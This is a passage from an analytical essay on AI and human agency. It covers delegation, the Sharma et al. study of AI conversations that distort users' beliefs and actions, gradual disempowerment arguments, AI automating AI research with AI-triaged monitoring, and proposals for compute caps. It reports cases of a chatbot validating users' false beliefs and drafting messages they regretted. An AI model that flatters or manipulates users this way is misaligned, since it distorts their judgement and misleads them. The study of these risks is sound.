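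Danaher considers two ways to live with this. In what he calls the cyborg utopia, people merge with technology to remain useful, much as Buterin hopes they will. According to Vector's review of his book *Automation and Utopia*, this would keep people economically valuable, but Danaher doubts how practical it would be. In the virtual utopia, people stop competing with machines and spend their time on activities they choose for their own sake, especially games.

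"Games" has a broad meaning here. You On AI Field Guide's *The Virtual Utopia* traces Danaher's idea to the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but that wouldn't be a game. Premise 1 is unpersuasive for activities like this, because a round of golf is still worth playing even if a machine never misses a putt.

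In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which no practical purpose requires human effort and people can even redesign human nature. He still sees a place there for sports and games, including climbing Everest. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that a climber in such a world could ask tiny robots to teleport them to the top. But it points out that people can already hire a helicopter, and that everyone regards this as cheating. Having an easier option doesn't spoil the climb for people who choose to make it.

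Doing something difficult by choice can give people challenge, skill and pride, but it can't make them needed. A nurse who takes up golf after thirty years of looking after patients may find it challenging and still miss being useful to others. In a 2026 essay in Life & Letters, a philosophy professor asks whether automating work would mean this kind of permanent loss, and quotes a reassuring answer from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless, yet we don't find our own lives meaningless.

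Amodei is right that people can lose their attachment to a particular kind of work. But those who stopped hunting took up other work that somebody needed, and in Bostrom's world there may be none. Relationships in which people want one another, and not just a service, would remain. A child who wants her father to watch her play football wants him there even if another spectator would be more attentive.

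### A right to decide

A right to make certain decisions protects people from being overruled, but still lets them get help. A patient who asks an AI to choose between two treatments is exercising that right, provided they can still reject the answer. The right is therefore a reason to object to an AI that takes over uninvited, but only a weak reason to object to one that people ask to act for them.

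A right to a human decision is different, because it belongs to the person the decision affects. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, included a limited version of this right. It restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit, but it allowed several exceptions.

There are good reasons to want such a right even if the machine makes fewer mistakes, because a person can listen to circumstances that the form had no space for and can be held responsible for the outcome. A clerk who signs whatever the program produces provides neither benefit. Because the right belongs to the applicant, the applicant should be free to waive it. Someone who expects a fairer hearing from an AI than from a prejudiced official has no reason to insist on the official, and the official's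 own agency does not entitle them to make the decision.

### Whose decision, whose cost, and can people take it back?

Likewise, if an AI would diagnose a patient more accurately than the doctor, the doctor's wish to use their own judgement is no reason to give the patient a worse diagnosis. Mill's proviso supports this objection, since the patient bears the risk. The patient's agency is different, because a patient who knows the odds and still prefers a human doctor is risking their own health.

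Defenders of delegation can also argue that it often gives people more agency. A blind person who has an AI read out their letters doesn't have to wait for a neighbour and can decide alone how to reply. A shopkeeper who can't program can have an AI build the stock system she has in mind. Both leave work to the AI and see more of their own decisions carried out, so the number of tasks people do by hand is a poor measure of their agency.

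Most of us already rely on machines to do things we couldn't do ourselves. Few people could pump their own water or navigate by the stars, and the rest don't seem to lead more limited lives because of it. Anyone who thinks that AI threatens human agency has to explain how relying on it differs from relying on these machines.

These objections leave room for human agency in some decisions but not in others. To tell which, it helps to ask whose decision it is, who is harmed if a person's choice turns out worse, and whether people can take back control after delegating.

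| Decision | Whose is it? | Who bears the cost of a worse choice? | Can people take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to go on holiday | The traveller's | Mostly the traveller | Yes, for the next trip |
| What a scan shows | The doctor's, on the patient's behalf | The patient | Only while enough doctors stay in practice |
| Whether to have an operation | The patient's | Mostly the patient | Until the operation starts |
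| How a town spends its money | The residents' | All the residents, including those who lost the vote | Only if the town keeps the power and the staff to do the work |

The traveller may accept a worse holiday for the pleasure of choosing it, without having to justify that to anyone. The answers support giving the scan to whoever reads it best, while leaving doctors enough practice to keep their skill. An AI could draft the town's budget, but the residents have good reason to keep the final vote, because they disagree about what the money is for and no measure of quality can settle that disagreement.

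If self-driving cars became much safer than human drivers, a person's love of driving would be a weak reason to let them keep risking other people's lives on public roads. On a private track, the risk would fall on people who had agreed to it. Danaher's and Bostrom's chosen difficulty could continue in places like this, even if human skill were dangerously poor by comparison.

A worse result for other people isn't always decisive, however. That depends mainly on whether they are entitled to the better one. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining games, people who traded by hand left less for the other players, but nobody owes a trading partner the best possible offer. A patient does have a claim on the doctor's best work.

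People need the ability to do a task, as well as permission, to take it back from an AI. A town that dismissed its finance staff could vote to end the AI's role and then find that nobody knew how to prepare a budget. The problem grows over time, because people born after the change never agreed to it. *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Reengineered* extends Nozick's thought experiment from one person's choice of a machine to the way building a world shapes the possible lives of others, including future generations. This is also the best answer to the comparison with water pumps. A pump takes over one task and leaves people to decide what to do with the water, but an AI could make those decisions too, and people could lose the experience they would need to start again.

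### Help that changes what people want

The three questions assume that people still judge for themselves whether the arrangement suits them. Someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage makes their own decision, bears many of the consequences, and can end the conversation at any time. But they may end up acting on a belief or standard they would have rejected beforehand.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for situational disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. This definition concerns one person in one situation, and is much narrower than a whole society's loss of influence.

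One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them to put economic needs above the environment when that isn't what they believe. Or they might submit a comment to the planners that the AI wrote for them and that misstates their view.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. They also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

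| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs of distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs of distorted actions | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
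| Signs of distorted value judgements | None detected |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The problem is also more common where decisions are most personal. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

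In the cases of distorted action, people typically sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and then regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me". Such a message can be better written than anything the sender would have produced and still fail, because the recipient also wants to know who is speaking.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference to another person or an AI. Children follow their parents' guidance and adults sometimes choose to let someone else take charge, and neither is harmful in itself. Losing a skill isn't harmful in itself either. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS is no less empowered by their definition, because the skill wasn't essential for seeing the world accurately or for judging and acting by the sailor's own values. Heavy reliance on AI therefore doesn't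 by itself show that someone has lost agency.

The figures are rough. Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, and people who regretted something later may never have told Claude, so the reported rates of actual distortion are probably too low. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

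Those ratings also point to a weakness in relying on people to take back what they delegate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those with signs that they had adopted false beliefs. They rated conversations much lower when there were signs of distorted actions. People who regret sending a message Claude wrote can stop asking it to write them, but they see no reason to stop if they are thanking Claude for confirming a false belief, such as that their family is spying on them.

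## Would competition push people aside whatever they chose?

A hospital can decide to have its radiologists keep reading scans, but it may have to reverse that decision if a rival uses AI instead and charges half as much. Good reasons for having people do a task matter less if everyone who acts on them goes out of business.

Suppose 100 firms could each gain 5 points a year by replacing their staff with AI. Suppose also that each firm that does so makes the country's institutions slightly less dependent on people, which leaves the 100 owners 8 points worse off in total, split equally. An owner who replaces staff gains 5 points and loses 0.08, so replacing them is better whatever the other owners do. But if all 100 do it, each gains 5 and loses 8, and although each chose sensibly, they all end up 3 points worse off than if they had all kept their staff.

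Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools helps explain the 5-point gain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains where the loss might come from. It argues that many such decisions could permanently end people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power and every one does what its owner asks.

### Why institutions serve people

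Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large institutions give people roughly what they want for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. This need is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

A café makes coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, less of the money reaches ordinary customers, and businesses have less reason to make what those customers want. Strikes also lose their force when an employer can replace the strikers with more copies of an AI.

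Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this need to the spread of public schooling and political rights, since a state that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has to offer them something. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and automating the police would remove that limit.

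Ideas also depend on people to spread, so a belief that badly harms those who hold it tends to disappear when their communities fail. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it has ruined its believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

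The argument about culture is the most speculative of the three, because most media still earn their money from human attention. The arguments about work and government have more history behind them, but slavery complicates both, because slave owners depended completely on the labour of people they gave no rights. People are protected by their ability to withhold something an institution needs, and a population that could once withhold its labour would lose that protection if AI could replace its labour.

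### How one loss leads to another

Governments can regulate companies, and voters can replace governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies also influence both. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people will have money to spend on the same kind of campaign, and success would bring them more money.

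A remedy for one problem can make another worse. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people can still buy food. But leverage shifts from them to the government, because they now depend on its payments and it no longer depends on their taxes. A law that lets officials restrict manipulative AI media would protect voters, but it would also give those officials more control over what voters see.

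This is a good reason to doubt that any single remedy would be enough. It doesn't show that the losses must build on one another, because improvements can spread through the same links. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and taxed cigarettes heavily, despite the industry's wealth. But those governments still had to answer to voters whose work and taxes they needed.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

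Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, or people's loss of influence over the institutions and decisions they depend on. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be richer than ever. Restrepo models an economy like this, in which labour's share of income falls towards zero without anyone's pay falling. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

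Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate traditional work and reach a wider audience, so in some ways their cultures are more vibrant than before. But those cultures are marginal in the states that now surround them.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, as Barnett fears. Suppliers might stop making things that people need because AI-run companies are better customers. Laws that AI drafted and interpreted might become so complicated that nobody could follow them without AI. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

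Relative disempowerment could look like success, with fast growth, less crime and better public services. Someone who accepts premise 4, that only the result matters, might be content with it. The best reply is that people would have lost their means of preventing something worse. If the food deliveries became unreliable, for example, people could complain but couldn't force anyone to fix them.

### The obsolescence regime

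Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who works at METR, uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a situation in which people who refuse to rely on AI can't compete with those who do. A company whose managers insisted on making their own decisions would lose its customers to one that let AI decide. An army whose generals planned their own battles would lose to one that followed an AI's plans. The generals might still sign every order, but they would lose if they refused many of the AI's suggestions.

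The obsolescence regime explains why people might be unable to opt out, but they might still do well under it if the AI everyone relies on has the right aims (premise 3). If the aims are wrong, people may not discover this until they depend on the AI too much to stop using it.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require wrong aims in that sense. An AI that loyally increases a company's profits still reduces the company's need for workers. Gradual disempowerment could also begin long before the obsolescence regime, because a government depends on its people a little less with each job that AI takes over. A country could also enter the obsolescence regime without its people losing power, if they still owned the AI and controlled the government. So better-aligned AI would remove much of the danger in the obsolescence regime, but Kulveit and colleagues think it wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual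 disempowerment.

### Could people keep power without doing the work?

The position of retired people suggests that power doesn't depend on being useful. Most do no paid work, yet they own property and vote in large numbers, and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. Shareholders can also collect income from companies without working for them. If everyone owned part of the AI economy and kept their vote, people might stay in charge of it in much the same way.

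But pensioners depend on judges, police officers and officials to enforce their claims, and most of those workers expect to retire one day. An AI official would have no such stake in the system. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership is a poor defence during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of their families stayed rich, so this example illustrates relative disempowerment and gives little support to claims of absolute disempowerment.

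Norway gives more reason for optimism. It has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. This suggests that law and habit can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, even if that dependence helped create them. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen if that need disappeared.

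Another objection is that AI could represent people as well as replace them. A tenant's AI could read the lease, find the illegal clause and negotiate with the landlord's AI at the same speed. Kulveit and colleagues list such delegates among the possible remedies. But a delegate can bargain only with what its owner has. If the landlord can easily let the flat to a data-centre company, even a skilled negotiator may get the tenant very little. A delegate also has to know what its owner wants, and conversations with AI can distort that. Delegates would be most useful for helping millions of tenants act together, since a large group still has votes and money when a single tenant has almost no leverage.

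One reader of thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that most people have much influence to lose. Strangers already decide how the electricity grid shares out power, whether the local hospital stays open and where the motorway goes. In the reader's view, replacing those strangers with AI that shared people's aims would be only a small loss for most of us. The reader concedes that AI systems differ in one important way, because they do not need a habitable environment around their data centres. A power station's manager has to breathe the same air as the people living nearby, which gives them some protection even if they never meet the manager.

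In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz considers the more radical response of accepting that people will lose control and trying to arrange a future that is still good for them. He thinks this is possible but very hard, and especially unlikely to work if people lose control unintentionally. The plan also relies heavily on premise 3, because nobody could correct the arrangement afterwards.

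The remaining objection is that companies adopt new technology slowly. They have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, and many AI projects will fail. Slow adoption would give people time to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about a gradual process, so slow adoption would mostly delay the outcome rather than change it. How much time is left depends on how far the handover has already gone.

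### How far has the handover gone?

AI companies are probably further ahead than anyone else, because they have the best models and the staff who know how to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without any human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
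|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they have learned to give the agents easier tasks, some of the rise in the table is not due to better AI.

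People still direct most of the work. In a September report, OpenAI wrote that researchers set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

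OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for an AI company, but the result suggests strong pressure on managers who have to choose between colleagues and agents.

At Anthropic, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work the company measured was fully autonomous. These figures are rough because Claude made some of the ratings behind them.

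Supervision is also moving to AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, describes a monitoring system that flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. This is a sensible use of people's time, but they rely on AI to choose the cases.

A company that refused to work this way would already be at a serious disadvantage. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If it explained all of it, a rival that stopped using AI would need almost two years to make the progress that Anthropic makes in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report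 that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace.

The evidence has serious limits. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Faster progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Still, AI development looks like the first industry to approach the obsolescence regime.

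Elsewhere people have handed over less of the work, but the AI is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client who used the best of these agents would still get work worse than a professional's on more than half of the projects, and would need someone to identify which ones.

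Even where AI does a large share of the work, output may rise much less than activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, from September 2026, describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Suppose coding became 2.8 times faster and each release needed as much code as before. By Amdahl's law, coding would have accounted for only about 36% of the time behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by at most about 56%.

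The other 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing the product, much of which people still do. That they are still necessary is good news for anyone who wants to keep people involved, but managers can also see where to look for the next gain. The study found that downloads did not rise to match the extra activity either, so part of the bottleneck may be that customers don't want more software, which a company can't change by removing its own staff.

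### Tools instead of autonomous general AI

If competition drives the handover, people who want to stop it need a limit that binds the competitors. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes one in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and at least as intelligent as top human experts. Companies could still build systems that lacked at least one of these properties. For example, a self-driving car acts on its own but can't run a business, and an AI that answers questions on every subject might be safe enough if it needed constant human direction.

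Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", but he uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky, whose tool only gives advice. Some of Aguirre's tools could act within a narrow field, so his proposal gives up less of the value that agents provide, which should make it easier to sustain.

Aguirre proposes that governments enforce the limit by tracking the computing power that goes into large AI systems and capping how much a company may use to train and run one. Security features in the chips could help enforce the caps, since only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems could qualify for protection from that liability. He thinks countries could begin with oversight and liability and work towards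 international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

Computing power is a good thing to regulate because inspectors can count chips. But a fixed cap would weaken as methods improved. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given system by three-quarters every year, a system that needs a thousand times the cap today would fit under it after five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of companies that had planned around the old one.

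In August 2026, OpenAI imposed extra security rules on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing that OpenAI gave to Astra-class experiments fell by 59%, but increased use by other models made up about 85% of the drop. The rules were meant to make work on one risky model safer, and they did. A limit on the overall pace of AI development would have to cover total computing, or companies would move the restricted computing to other work.

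Aguirre was also writing in March 2025, when he could describe autonomy as the property AI systems lagged in. Companies now sell general-purpose agents, and programmers use them for much of the week. A strict version of his limit would take away products people already depend on, which is politically harder than preventing their release.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

A cap that bound only one of the two leading AI powers could not last long. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

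Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The countries can continue the discussion through an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which Axios reported the United States had announced after an earlier summit in September.

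Public statements at this level make it easier for officials to negotiate, and a leader who breaks one may suffer some political damage. But they are much weaker than a treaty, and neither government has published a definition of human control that the other could hold it to. An officer who approves an AI's list of targets in two seconds is "involved" but could hardly catch its mistakes. The statements are also about control of AI in general and in war. They leave each country free to replace its workers and officials as fast as it likes, which worries Kulveit and colleagues most.

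### What would make a limit last?

A ban on replacing staff could solve the 100 firms' problem, provided that owners didn't gain by breaking it. An owner who breaks the ban gains 4.92 points, so the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be more than that. If inspectors catch half of the offenders, a fine of 10 points is just enough.

Now suppose better AI raises the gain from replacing staff from 5 points to 50. The fine has to rise to about 100 points. The owners also stop wanting the ban, because each would gain 50 points and lose only 8 if everyone replaced their staff. The ban then depends on people who would be harmed and don't own a firm, such as employees who would lose their jobs. They can defend it only if they keep enough votes, money or ability to disrupt production. The more value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it, which is why Kulveit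 and colleagues expect most limits of this kind to serve only as stopgaps.

Foreign competition can defeat even a perfectly enforced ban. If firms abroad replace their staff and sell the same goods for less, customers will buy from them. The country then needs either an agreement with its rivals or a way to remove their advantage, such as a tax on imports made without human workers. Customs officers would struggle to tell how many people had made a product. Counting chips is easier, so an agreement on computing power would probably be more stable than one on employment or human control.

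AI companies have some reason to want such an agreement, since none can slow down alone without falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on the pace of the most advanced AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated this way. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor those figures. Rivals are more likely to trust a limit if someone outside the company checks it, although METR's experience suggests that the evaluators would also need the right to publish what they find.

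Competition is weaker in some parts of life, and limits on AI can last there without a treaty. A town whose residents vote on the budget may decide more slowly than one that leaves it to an AI, but the faster town can't take over the slower one's schools and roads. The residents can keep the vote for as long as they accept the delay. A car maker or an army has much less freedom to do the same, because how much delay it can survive depends on how fast its rivals are.
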